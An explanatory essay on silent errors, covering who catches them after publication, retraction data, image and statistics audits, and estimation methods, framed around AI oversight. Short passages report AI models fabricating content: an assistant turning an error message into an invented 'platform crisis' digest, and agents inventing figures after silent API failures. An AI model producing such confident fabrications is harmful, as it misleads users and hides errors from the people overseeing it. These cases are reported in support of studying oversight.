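# Who catches silent errors after publication, and what that means for overseeing AI

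## Silent errors and how a detection rate is measured

A silent error is a mistake that goes unnoticed until someone checks, because the text reads well or the program runs. Scientists, journalists, lawyers and doctors have always made such errors, and some of these professions have usable records of who found them and how long it took. Those records are now relevant to artificial intelligence, because AI systems produce more fluent text and working code than people can fully check before it is released.

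On 17 April 2024 the journal *Nature* published "The economic commitment of climate change", in which three researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany put the cost of climate change at $38 trillion a year by 2049. The economic data for one country, Uzbekistan, contained anomalies large enough to distort the results for the whole world, but nothing in the paper revealed them. People accessed the paper more than 300,000 times and other researchers cited it 168 times, according to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers withdrawn scientific papers. Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) reported that central banks used it widely. In July 2024 *Nature* issued a correction for some rows of data misprinted as decimals, but the correction did not fix the Uzbek figures.

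On 6 August 2025, nearly sixteen months after the paper appeared, the journal published a critique of it. The paper projected a 62% cut in world output by 2100, which the critics noted was about three times as large as similar earlier estimates. When they left out Uzbekistan, the projection came close to those estimates. The institute announced a revised analysis the same day, in *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025). A week later, a second critique criticized the paper's statistics. The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction.

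Loud errors, by contrast, can be caught within minutes. In November 2026 volunteers were tidying a long mathematical proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One of them deleted eight items that seemed to be unused. At least one was in use, but a text search had missed it because its name came after a dot. The project no longer compiled, and three minutes after the deletion went in, a second change restored six of the eight items. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) describe this episode in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, along with a quieter error from the same clean-up. Another deletion removed five items that it was never meant to touch, but the project still compiled, so no alarm led anyone to the mistake.

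### What keeps an error silent

A mistake that is obvious in one setting can be silent in another. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied online data services used by AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by calling other programs. One people-search service used the code "vp" for vice presidents. A query with "vp" returned 28,417 people at companies of a certain size. The same query with "vice_president" returned zero people and the usual success code, so it looked as if those companies had no vice presidents.

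Li and colleagues then sent deliberately altered queries to services from 27 vendors. When a service published its permitted values in a form a computer can check, all 111 bad values produced an error message. When a service described them only in prose, 44 of 61 bad values failed silently. AI models that ran into these silent failures tried another value in 12% of cases and never recovered the right answer. In another 12%, they invented a figure. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose gateway raised 110 of the 111 error messages, so they have an interest in the remedy. They have, however, released the record of every call.

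Automatic quality checks can miss a silent error as completely as readers do. Between 2001 and 2005, one laboratory published five papers on the structures of two proteins, all based on X-ray data in which an in-house program had flipped a sign. The flip turned the maps into mirror images, and the laboratory later retracted all five papers. *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (2009) repeats the flip on good data from an unrelated protein. The correct data scored 73.5% and the flipped data 73.6% on one of the measures specialists use to judge such work. The published models fit their data poorly, but the laboratory had attributed this to disorder in the crystals.

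Language models can also turn a loud error into a silent one. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant, built on several such models, that collects notes and sends its owner digests. A malformed character caused a request to fail, and the error message ended up in the stored text that a model was to summarize. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No such crisis had occurred, but the assistant delivered the analysis as a routine digest, and all the automated tests passed.

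### Why AI developers would rely on errors found in use

In post-hoc review, people check an output after it has been published, filed with a court, sent to a customer or otherwise released. Deployment-time feedback is information about a model's errors in real use, such as ratings, complaints and incident reports, that developers use to correct the model. Both matter to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI reliably when it produces too much work, or work too difficult, for people to check unaided. Some scalable oversight designs depend on deployment-time feedback.

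The Lean proof that the volunteers were tidying runs to more than 17 million lines, most of them written by an AI system, and Takamatsu and colleagues note that no human has read all of it. A computer checks the proof's logic. Most AI output has no such checker, and paying people to read it all before release would cost more than the output is worth. Rare faults are another reason to look for errors after release. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will probably not appear in a test of 10,000, but will appear about ten times in the first million real ones. Drug regulators monitor medicines after approval for the same reason. Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014) explain in *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* that trials before marketing fail to identify rare events.

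Automated tests can also miss faults that nobody thought to test for. Wu reviewed 15 silent failures of the assistant and found that its automated audit, as it stood beforehand, could not have caught any of them, though there was a partial early warning in two. In 12 cases, the audit's designers had never considered that kind of failure. With the checks added after each incident, the audit would have blocked at least half of the same class of failure in 13 of the 15 cases. Wu found new problems by using the assistant, and the added checks then guarded against their return, roughly as a developer would hope. But Wu had designed the system and set aside half an hour a week to look for faults in it. Ordinary users have less reason to look, and may not know what a correct answer would have been.

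### The correction chain

An error has to pass three steps before anyone puts it right. Someone notices it, someone reports it, and the body responsible acts. The share of errors that end up corrected is therefore a product:

share corrected = share noticed × share of those reported × share of those acted on

If readers notice half of all errors and report half of those, and half of the reports lead to corrections, one error in eight is corrected. The share of errors corrected can't exceed the lowest of these three rates. A company that acts on every complaint within an hour still leaves at least nine in ten errors uncorrected if its users notice only one in ten.

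The steps fail for different reasons. Noticing an error takes knowledge and some motive to check. Reporting it takes effort and usually brings the reporter nothing. A person who spots a wrong answer from a chatbot, for example, can ask again instead. Acting on the report depends on an author, an editor or a company that may not welcome the news. In the climate case, the critics noticed the problem and reported it in public, and the authors agreed, but the retraction still took four more months. Leroy and colleagues describe a similar sequence for drug side effects: the reaction occurs, a doctor diagnoses it and someone reports it. They add that under-reporting is widespread even for serious events.

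Even an explicit warning may not prevent errors. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) gave AI agents suspect data with a warning attached. Many agents mentioned the warning and lowered their stated confidence, yet 70.1% of the answers were still wrong. A short instruction that allowed the reply "cannot be determined" cut that to 18.2%. The agents had noticed the problem but lacked an accepted way to act on it, as also happens with people.

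The detection rate measures the first step and is the share of all errors present that someone finds within a stated time. Public records mostly show errors that passed all three steps, so the share of errors corrected is a lower bound on the detection rate and may be well below it.

### Why a list of caught errors gives no rate

A detection rate is the number of errors caught divided by the total number of errors, including those nobody caught. A database of retracted papers or a newspaper's corrections column lists only the caught errors, so it would be the same length whether readers caught ten out of twenty or ten out of ten thousand. The list may grow from one year to the next because there were more errors or because people checked more.

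The US drug regulator has had to explain this to the public for years. "Rates of occurrence cannot be established with reports", the FDA states in slides on its database of suspected side effects. It adds that publicity and time on the market influence how many reports arrive. In a notice on its current system, quoted by the law firm Reed Smith, the agency says this is because people may under-report and the system lacks information on how often people used the product.

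In Wu's paper, people reading the assistant's output caught roughly 70% of the 22 silent failures on the list. This is the share of listed failures that people caught, not the share of all silent failures. The list includes only incidents that someone had found and fully investigated, and Wu points out that failures still silent are absent from it. The human detection rate for that system could be 60% or 6%. Such a list also leans toward errors that are easy to see, so it is a poor guide to what the uncaught ones look like.

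### Four ways to learn how many errors there were

An audit finds the total number of errors, the denominator of the detection rate, by checking everything or a random sample. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 1,030 logs of AI agents at work that confirmed 170 silent failures. With a random sample, the total has to be estimated. Suppose a journal has published 10,000 papers, and auditors find serious errors in 10 of 200 drawn at random. That is 5%, which suggests about 500 faulty papers in all. If the journal has corrected 15 papers for such errors, it has corrected about 3% of the faulty ones. Because the estimate rests on only ten cases, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 270 to 900.

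Auditors also miss errors. If these auditors found only seven in ten, the journal has closer to 700 faulty papers, and its record is worse than it looked. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops methods for this problem that estimate the defect rate and the inspectors' detection rate together.

A researcher can insert errors on purpose and count how many a checker finds. This precisely measures recall, the share of errors that the checker catches, because the researcher knows the total. However, planted errors may not resemble natural ones, and checkers who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully than usual. Some software researchers addressed the first problem by using real mistakes. In experiments that Takamatsu and colleagues recount, professionals inspected documents into which the experimenters had reinserted 15 to 29 defects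 found earlier.

The method works on automated checks too. Wu's team regularly broke the assistant on purpose to see whether each new check would detect the fault. One did not, and while looking for the reason, the team found that 67 existing checks had been running empty code, and passing, for months.

Researchers can look for errors in a text, such as a newspaper story, by sending it to the people it is about and asking what is wrong with it. These people need no training, and they can spot mistakes that no outside reader could, because they know their own age, their job and what they told the reporter. But they can judge only their own part of the story, and they may count an unflattering description as an error. People with a grievance may also be more likely to reply.

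**Capture-recapture.** The last method needs no answer key. Biologists devised it to count animals: catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see what share of the next catch bears a mark. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply the reasoning to any search by two people. Suppose two checkers read the same body of work independently. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, and 12 errors are on both lists. The second checker has found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If all errors are equally easy to find, that checker has presumably found 30% of the whole, and 30 errors are 30% of 100. In one line:

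estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the checkers found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors, so they missed about 42. This estimate is much less certain when the overlap is small. Webster and Kemp's refined formula puts the number missed at about 46, with a standard deviation of 21. In their example of a literature search, where the overlap was large, one reader found 177 relevant papers and the other 265, with 171 in common. The estimated number that both readers missed is only about four.

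The method's weak point is its assumption that all errors are equally easy to find. If 50 of the 100 errors are easy to find and 50 are hard, the first checker might find 35 easy ones and 5 hard ones, and the second 25 and 5. Their totals are still 40 and 30, but because both find mostly easy errors, they will have about 18 in common instead of 12. The estimate then falls to 40 × 30 / 18, or about 67. That would leave about 15 errors unfound, when there are really 48. Errors that neither checker is able to find don't affect the estimate at all. Webster and Kemp therefore treat the result as a lower bound when some items are harder to find than others, and argue that a lower bound is better than no estimate.

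Other faults make the estimate too high. If the two checkers use methods that tend to catch different errors, the overlap shrinks and the estimate grows. False alarms also raise it. Suppose 5 of the second checker's 30 reported errors are not errors, so that its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 25 in 30. The correct total is then 40 × 25 / 12, or about 83, and the estimate of 100 is a fifth too high. The checkers' shared preference for easy cases seems the bigger worry for silent errors, which are by definition ones that people tend to read past.

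### Errors too recent to have been caught

Measuring before readers have had time to catch errors distorts both the detection rate and the delay, the time from publication to public correction. Suppose a journal has existed for five years and publishes ten faulty papers a year. Readers catch four of each ten after one year and the other six after six years, so they eventually catch them all. Today, however, only 16 of the 50 have been caught, or 32%, because the latest ten papers are less than a year old and none has reached six years. This problem is called right-censoring. Recent errors are counted as uncaught even though readers have had little time to catch them. The remedy is to measure detection within a fixed period after publication and exclude papers younger than that. Of the 40 faulty papers that are at least a year old, readers caught 16 within a year, so the one-year detection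 rate is 40%.

Estimates of the delay are biased in the same direction. Every error caught so far at this journal took one year to catch, so the median computed from the list of corrections is one year, while the true median is six years. Errors that take longer to catch are not on the list yet. Statisticians call this version of the problem right truncation, because the uncaught cases are absent from the data altogether. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, illustrate it with people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Anyone in that group whose symptoms began on 31 March must have died within days, so the time from symptoms to death looks shorter than it was.

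The gap can be large in real data. Leroy and colleagues studied 64 French reports of lymphoma in patients who had taken a class of drugs for arthritis and similar diseases. The uncorrected average time from first treatment to lymphoma was 135 weeks. Correcting for truncation raised it to 193 weeks under the statistical curve that fitted best, with a plausible range from 150 to 432, and to more than 560 weeks under two other curves. The corrected figures differ so much because each curve makes different assumptions about the long delays. Seaman and colleagues stress that data of this kind cannot show what share of cases takes longer than the period observed. An audit can at least show how many old errors remain uncorrected.

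## Retracted papers: who raised the alarm and how long it took

A retraction is a public notice from a journal that readers should no longer rely on a paper it published. The climate paper in *Nature* was retracted. A retracted paper normally stays online, clearly labeled, with a notice that gives the reason. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) describes the other remedies. A correction, also called an erratum, fixes a minor flaw that doesn't invalidate the findings. An expression of concern warns readers while an investigation continues. A publisher can also remove a paper from its site.

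### The Retraction Watch Database

Two journalists, Ivan Oransky and Adam Marcus, founded Retraction Watch in 2010 because journals explained so few of their retractions. Its database is the most complete public list of retractions. Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly papers, bought the database in 2023 and made it free to use. Each entry lists the paper's authors, journal, publication date, retraction date, and one or more of 111 coded reasons for the retraction.

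The database leaves out most errors that journals fix with an ordinary correction. Oppenlaender downloaded it in February 2026 and found 49,268 entries for ten publishers, of which 46,087 were retractions and only 790 were corrections. It may also lack papers that a publisher has removed. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, keeps such papers in a closed archive, so outsiders can't count them. Publishers also often give little reason for a retraction. The engineering society IEEE gave little or no explanation for 9,526 of its 10,094 retractions. The database also has no field for who first noticed the error.

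Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record. RetractBASE, an open database of retracted work, lists 6,844 retraction notices for 2025, 18.5% fewer than for 2024. Its compilers think mass retractions in 2024 may explain the drop, but some of the latest notices may also be missing from the database.

*The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) covers 107 million papers published from 1992 to 2021. Journals had retracted 0.12% of the papers from 2021, or about one in 830. This share had doubled roughly every five and a half years since 1992, but the researchers can't tell how much of the growth comes from worse papers and how much from better detection.

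Publishers also differ in how readily they retract, so a low retraction rate doesn't prove that a publisher's papers are sound. Oppenlaender counted about 4 retractions per 10,000 papers at Elsevier, 27 at the nonprofit PLoS and 320 at Hindawi. Hindawi, which belongs to Wiley, was a target of paper mills, businesses that fabricate papers and sell authorship. ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high". Its first retraction in the database dates from 2020, 23 years after it opened its digital library. Of its retractions, 98% cite compromised peer review, and nearly all of those came from a single incident.

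### Who raised the alarm

Much of the public criticism of published papers appears on PubPeer, a website opened in 2012 where people can comment on any paper, anonymously if they wish. Its most active users include sleuths, people who look for faults in published research on their own initiative. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop, writing as deevybee (2026) in *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles*, checked how often a PubPeer comment came before a retraction. She started with a list of more than 134,000 papers that journals had retracted, withdrawn or removed, and selected the 800 with at least 100 citations for which this happened between 2021 and 2025. She then read the comments on each paper, because many comments only note a retraction that has already happened.

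Bishop found that someone had commented on 58% of the 800 papers before the journal acted. She had expected 10 to 20%. The ten most prolific people with stable names or pseudonyms were each the first to comment on between 9 and 50 papers. Together they were first on 27% of the 800, or nearly half of those with an earlier comment. Their true share may be higher, since some people use a new pseudonym for every comment.

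A comment posted before a retraction did not necessarily lead to it. The journal may already have been investigating, or the commenter may have been repeating a complaint that someone else had made in private. On the other hand, the 58% leaves out outsiders who wrote only to the editor. The sample also consists of widely read papers, and Bishop warns that less-cited papers include many paper-mill articles that publishers retracted in bulk. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, found that 79% of the papers with suspected faults on PubPeer came from the top quarter of journals by impact, which publish about 44% of all papers. This may be because those journals attract more fraud or just because they have more readers.

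Bishop's 800 papers are also all ones that somebody caught, so her count gives no detection rate for the volunteers.

Retraction notices seldom show who raised the alarm. Vuong (2020), in *Retractions*, studied 2,046 notices and found that 53% did not name who initiated the retraction. Authors alone initiated 301 of the retractions (15%), and editors and authors agreed on another 11%. Authors therefore acted alone in nearly a third of the cases where the notice named an initiator. This is encouraging, but the person who initiates a retraction may not be the one who noticed the problem, since an author may request it after a reader points out the error.

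Vuong also checked whether authors had anticipated the problems that led to retraction. Of 434 retracted papers, only 38 discussed their own limitations, even when suggestions for future research were counted. Just four of the 38 mentioned weaknesses that resembled the reason for the retraction.

The referees who read these papers before publication did somewhat better. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of peer review in identifying issues leading to retractions*, obtained 260 referee reports on 160 papers that journals later retracted. They left out papers retracted for administrative reasons that no referee could have spotted. Two people read each report to see what the referee had recommended and whether the referee had mentioned the problem that later led to the retraction.

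Only 21 reports (8.1%) advised rejection. Nearly half (49.2%) advised accepting the paper as it was or after minor changes, and the rest asked for major changes. In 68 reports (26.2%), the referee raised at least one concern related to the later retraction. These reports covered 59 of the 160 papers, so referees had given some warning about more than a third of them before publication. For 15 papers, a referee praised the aspect that later led to the retraction.

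These rates don't measure how well referees do in general, because the sample excludes papers that journals rejected after a referee spotted a fatal flaw. For 102 of the papers the researchers had only one report, and another referee may have seen the fault. They were also lenient about what counted as a warning. When a retraction notice said only that the results were unreliable, they counted any doubt about the results. Still, experts had read all these papers closely, and most of their reports contained no hint of the problem.

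### How long it took

Joëts and Mignon (2025), in *Slaying the Undead*, calculated the delay from publication to retraction for 25,480 research articles in the Retraction Watch Database. The mean was 1,045 days, or nearly three years, and the median was 640 days. A quarter of the papers were retracted within 285 days, and another quarter took at least 1,387 days. The longest delay was 81 years.

A few very long delays pull the mean far above the median. Suppose journals retract five papers after 200, 400, 600, 1,000 and 10,000 days. The median is 600 days, and would still be 600 if the last paper had taken 2,000 days. The mean is 2,440 days, longer than four of the five delays. The median therefore better describes a typical retracted paper, while the mean better reflects the total time that faulty papers stood uncorrected.

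Venturini and colleagues estimate a median delay of about two years for papers published in the last decade of their data, with a plausible range of one to three. For papers from 1992 it was about 21 years. They interpret the fall as a sign of faster detection, which probably explains some of it, since PubPeer didn't exist in the 1990s. But part of the fall results from the right truncation described earlier. The researchers collected their data in October 2025, so the longest delay they could observe was 33 years for a paper from 1992 but only six for one from 2019. The same problem affects Joëts and Mignon's finding that the delay shrinks by 7% with each later year of publication, because they too had data only on papers already retracted.

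The typical delay also depends heavily on the publisher. The figures below come from Oppenlaender's analysis.

| Publisher | Retractions | Median delay (days) | Mean delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 10,094 | 41 | 64 |
| ACM | 354 | 189 | 200 |
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 480 | 541 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 558 | 1,100 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 643 | 1,081 |
| IOS Press | 1,671 | 651 | 908 |
| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 758 | 982 |
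| SAGE | 1,217 | 818 | 1,142 |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 940 | 1,465 |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 1,568 | 1,825 |

PLoS looks the slowest to retract by far, but a publisher that goes back over old papers will have longer delays on its record than one that leaves them alone. PLoS also retracts more papers per 10,000 than most of the others, for a wide range of reasons, so its delays don't show that its editors are the least careful.

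**Batch retractions.** Some of the shortest delays in the table come from publishers that retracted hundreds or thousands of papers at a time. ACM issued 347 of its 354 retractions in one quarter of 2021, when it withdrew the proceedings of two conferences over compromised peer review. At least half of its retracted papers have a delay of exactly 189 days, so its median delay reflects the timing of one decision. Hindawi issued most of its retractions in 2022 and 2023 as it cleared out paper-mill articles, and half of its delays fall between 378 and 621 days.

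A large batch of retractions can distort the average delay between publication and retraction. If a journal has retracted ten papers, one after each whole number of years from one to ten, the mean and median delays are both 5.5 years. If its publisher then discovers a paper mill and retracts 20 articles, all published a year and a half earlier, the median drops to 1.5 years and the mean to 2.8, even though readers are no quicker to find errors in ordinary papers. The median drops further because the batch makes up most of the list. If the 20 articles had been 15 years old, both figures would have risen.

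Hindawi and IEEE account for 47% of the retractions in the table. The mean delay across all ten publishers is about 760 days, but without those two it is about 1,150. The longer figure is probably the better estimate for errors that people find one at a time.

Some of the delay comes after someone has found the error. According to Ortega and Delgado-Quirós, journals took 541 days from the public comment on PubPeer to issue a retraction and 296 days to issue an erratum, and readers could go on using the paper in the meantime. Joëts and Mignon found that retractions took about 16% longer when the journal or publisher had investigated, other things being equal.

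### What happened after a report

PubPeer shows faults that people reported whether or not a journal responded, so researchers can use it to study the last step of the correction chain separately. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós collected comments from the site in 2019 and 2020 and discarded those posted by automated accounts. They sorted 17,244 papers by keywords in the comments, and the sorting was right 88% of the time in a manual check of 4,000 comments. Some comments were praise or ordinary scientific disagreement, but for 14,290 papers, commenters alleged a problem that a journal ought to address, such as an honest error, a faulty method, a manipulated image or plagiarism.

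Journals had issued a retraction, correction or expression of concern for 3,070 of these papers, or 21.5%. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry* had acted on 38% of its suspect papers and *Oncotarget*, a cancer journal, on 13%.

This could be too harsh on the journals, since nobody had verified the complaints and some were surely wrong. An editor who looked into a complaint and found nothing wrong would usually not announce it. Some cases were also still open. To allow for the open cases, Ortega and Delgado-Quirós assumed that the upward trend among older papers continued in a straight line, and projected that journals would eventually act on 34% of suspect papers from 2019.

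The response rate also depends on which problems journals should act on. In 2017 Wager and Veitch examined an early set of PubPeer comments and concluded that only nine papers, or 7%, needed action from the journal. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós reviewed the same classification and thought the number should be 31, because they included honest errors and problems of method. Journals had issued five notices, which is a response rate of 16% if 31 papers needed action but could be more than half if only nine did.

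Other evidence still points to a low rate. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* audited research on a type of brain hemorrhage. The auditors themselves reported many of the problems, and by July 2025 journals had corrected 55 of the 243 problematic papers and retracted 19.

Journals respond much more often when the report comes from an official body. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós cite two studies of papers that US authorities had named in misconduct cases. Journals had published notices for 83% of the papers in one study and 73% in the other. A formal finding spares the editor an investigation and makes it harder for the authors to object. Even so, about a fifth of the papers had no notice.

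Journals act on few ordinary complaints, so a list of retractions greatly understates what readers notice. Journals had acted on fewer than a quarter of the suspect papers on PubPeer. Even if only half the complaints were sound, readers had noticed about twice as many real faults as journals had dealt with.

### Whether publicity made the difference

Paul Brookes, a biologist at the University of Rochester, had an unusual chance to compare public and private complaints. In the second half of 2012 he ran an anonymous blog about suspicious data in published papers, mostly images that seemed duplicated or spliced. Readers sent him the cases, and he checked each one before posting. Legal threats forced him to close the site in January 2013. By then he had posted concerns about 274 papers and had another 223 papers he had not yet made public. For both groups, the readers had also sent their complaints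 to the journals, universities and funders.

*Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature* (Brookes, 2014) reports that by December 2013, journals had retracted 16 of the public papers and corrected 47, compared with 2 retractions and 5 corrections among the private papers. The retraction rate was 6.5 times as high for the public papers, and the correction rate was 7.7 times as high. Overall, journals had retracted or corrected 23% of the public papers and 3.1% of the private ones.

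The comparison is better than most of its kind because Brookes did not plan to split the papers into two groups. He used the same sources and standards for both, and he says he would have posted all the papers if the site had not shut down. The papers came from journals of similar standing and had similar numbers of suspicious images. But the groups differed in other ways that could explain some of the gap.

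One possible explanation is that journals had 12 to 17 months to deal with the public papers but only about a year for the private ones, which Brookes received between November 2012 and January 2013. If journals acted at a steady pace, the extra time would explain a difference of about 20%, far less than sevenfold. It would explain more if journals rarely finish dealing with a paper in the first year, which is plausible given how long retractions take.

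The private papers were also nearly three years older on average. Within the public group, the papers that journals corrected were about two years newer than those they took no action on, so age probably mattered. Brookes suggests that journals feel less pressure over older papers because the US Office of Research Integrity investigates allegations only within six years, and because the original data may be gone.

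The papers were not independent of one another either. They came from 75 laboratories in the public group and 62 in the private group, and a journal or university that looks into one paper from a laboratory may well look at the rest. If we count laboratories instead of papers, 28 of the 75 public ones (37%) had at least one paper corrected or retracted, compared with 6 of the 62 private ones (10%), which reduces the gap to about fourfold. The ratio for retractions alone is fragile because it depends on two private cases, and two more would have cut it from 6.5 to 3.3.

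Brookes could not confirm that every journal had received the complaint. Any private report that never arrived would make journals look less responsive to private reports than they were. Outsiders can't check the cases because he released only anonymized data. In comments PeerJ published, one referee was reluctant to judge the paper without seeing the data. In PeerJ's *Interview with an Author*, Brookes called it "tempting to speculate" that publicity was the cause and pointed to the caveats, though he concluded in the paper's abstract that online discussion "enhances" correction.

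Publicity probably caused part of the difference, since none of these problems seems large enough to produce a fourfold gap alone. Publicity plausibly matters because an editor can leave a private email unanswered without anyone knowing. Brookes quotes someone who reported problems in five papers and then sent 15 more emails to the journal, its board members and the society that oversees it, without getting a reply. A public post also lets a university see all the suspect papers from one laboratory together. Among laboratories where journals had acted on any flagged paper, they dealt with 62% of the flagged papers in the public group and 27% in the private group. Still, the effect is probably smaller than sevenfold, and the private group is a single collection of papers, mostly with image problems, from one area of biology.

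### Fraud and honest mistakes

Much of this evidence concerns fraud. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós cite a 2012 study of more than 2,000 retractions that attributed 67.4% of them to misconduct, and 64% of the papers in their own sample had drawn allegations of manipulation. RetractBASE lists fake peer review as the most common reason for retraction. A researcher who invents data tries to make them look right and may obstruct anyone who asks questions. Nobody protects an honest mistake this way, at least until someone points it out, so readers may catch ordinary errors sooner and more often than the retraction record suggests.

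Journals seem to respond to honest errors about as often as to manipulation. They had issued notices for 21.1% of the papers with honest errors alleged on PubPeer and 20.5% of those with alleged manipulation. The first group had only 408 papers, so its true rate could be a few points higher or lower, but there is no sign that editors deal with honest errors much more often, even though an erratum for an honest error accuses nobody.

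The evidence is less clear on whether people notice honest mistakes more easily than fraud. Joëts and Mignon found that, compared with unexplained withdrawals, retractions over data problems took about 51% longer and those over referencing problems took 17% less time. They attribute the delay to the work of verifying data and confirming misconduct. But their category of data problems includes both fabrication and innocent errors, so it can't separate the effect of concealment from the difficulty of checking the data.

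Some kinds of fraud are easier for a stranger to detect. A duplicated image is visible to anyone who compares two figures, and plagiarized text matches its source. The flipped sign in the protein laboratory's software left no such trace, and neither does a wrong cell in an unpublished spreadsheet. Sleuths also tend to go after misconduct. Honest errors made up only 2.4% of the papers that Ortega and Delgado-Quirós classified, and faulty methods another 6.9%. Honest errors are surely more common in science than that, so most of them probably go unreported.

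Referee reports support the same conclusion. Zheng and colleagues grouped papers that journals had retracted for bias or for errors in methods or analysis, none of which implies an attempt to deceive. Only 17 of the 55 reports on those papers mentioned a related problem. Referees did worse with plagiarism, which they raised in 11 of 103 reports.

The main reason to expect better results for honest mistakes is that authors may well report them, whereas a fraudster will not report the fraud. In Vuong's sample, authors initiated 301 retractions on their own, which suggests that some do report their errors despite the stigma. But they first have to discover the error, or accept it when someone else discovers it.

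Retraction lists miss most of the honest errors that journals correct. Of the 86 notices that journals issued for honest errors in Ortega and Delgado-Quirós's sample, about 83 were errata, which rarely appear in the Retraction Watch Database. The data on delays and on who raised the alarm therefore describe mainly the serious cases, and much less is known about the ordinary mistakes that journals correct without retracting the paper.

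## Published papers re-checked for errors nobody had reported

Several research teams have searched thousands of published papers for one kind of fault, whether or not anyone had complained. Their audits show how many errors there were to find, which a list of retractions does not. They mostly cover faults outsiders can confirm from the published material alone, such as a photograph used twice or an internally inconsistent statistic.

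### Duplicated images

The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik examined the images in 20,621 biomedical papers from 40 journals, published between 1995 and 2014. All the papers mentioned Western blots, a laboratory test whose result is a photograph of dark protein bands. She looked for photographs that appeared twice in one paper as if they showed different experiments. Two colleagues reviewed every suspected case, and a paper counted only if all three agreed. They found duplications in 782 papers, or 3.8% (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016, *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*).

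The true share is probably higher. In Retraction Watch's *10 years ago, Elisabeth Bik published a preprint heard around the world*, an interview from April 2026, Bik said she spent about a minute on each paper and must have missed many problems. She also compared images only within a paper, so she could not catch a photograph reused from another paper. The team left out papers that journals had already retracted or corrected for the same fault, so the audit can't show what share of such errors someone had caught before Bik looked.

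Bik reported all 782 papers to the journals in 2014 and 2015. Her early count of the results, given in Science Chronicle's *Manipulation within a photo should always result in a retraction* (2019), shows what journals do with a report from an expert.

| Outcome for the 782 papers | July 2019 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted | 44 | 177 |
| Expression of concern | 2 | 42 |
| Corrected | 196 | 256 |
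| No action | 540 | 307 |
| Share acted on | 31% | 61% |

By 2019, journals had acted on fewer than a third of these reports. That share has since roughly doubled, and journals were still working through the list in 2024, when one retracted a paper that Bik had reported in 2015. But a decade after the journals received the evidence, 307 papers still had no notice of any kind.

The response was much better at *Molecular and Cellular Biology*. Bik and others screened 960 of its papers from 2009 to 2016 and found duplicated images in 59 (6.1%), according to Science Chronicle (2018). Investigators asked the papers' authors for their original data and examined the figures with forensic software, one investigator explained in Retraction Watch's *35,000 papers may need to be retracted for image doctoring* (2018). The journal corrected 42 papers and retracted 5, acting on 80% of the cases.

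One image audit allows a rough estimate of how many faults people catch unprompted. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* grew out of a planned review of treatments for a type of brain hemorrhage. The researchers became suspicious because hundreds of compounds seemed to work in animals but none works in patients. They checked all 608 papers with software that compares images against a library of about 75 million others, and found problems in 243 papers (40%).

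Of the 243 faulty papers, journals had corrected nine and retracted three for reasons unrelated to the audit, and other PubPeer users had flagged five. People other than the auditors had therefore publicly caught between 12 and 17 of them, or 5 to 7%. Some readers may have noticed a fault and told only the editor, or nobody. The auditors' own posts, which began in August 2023, also left less for others to find, but by then roughly half of the faulty papers had been in print for at least five years. The auditors checked this field because its results looked implausible, so it may be worse than most. In nine of the 55 papers that journals corrected, the auditors found a new problem or one that the correction had missed.

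### Statistics that contradict themselves

Psychologists usually report a statistical test as three items: a test statistic, one or two numbers called degrees of freedom that generally reflect the sample size, and a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below .05. Anyone can recompute the p-value from the other two items, and a free program called statcheck does this for every result it can read in an article.

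Suppose a paper reports a test statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value below .05. The exact p-value for 2.0 is .055, which isn't significant. But the 2.0 may have been rounded down from 2.05, which has a p-value of .0498, so statcheck doesn't flag the result. If the paper had reported 2.00, rounding couldn't explain the mismatch and statcheck would flag it.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program on 30,717 articles from eight journals. It found readable results in 16,695 of them. In 49.6% of those articles, at least one p-value didn't match its test, and 12.9% had a gross inconsistency, meaning the recomputed p-value fell on the other side of .05. Only 1.4% of individual results were grossly inconsistent, but the median article contained 11 results, so it had many chances to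 include one.

The researchers compared statcheck with people who had checked 49 articles by hand. Statcheck could read only about two-thirds of the results found by hand. It marked 7.2% of results as inconsistent, compared with 4.3% by hand, mainly because it counts "p = .000" as an error and fails to recognize some legitimate adjustments. The rates for gross inconsistencies were nearly the same, at 1.0% for statcheck and 0.9% by hand, so 12.9% is the more reliable of the two headline figures.

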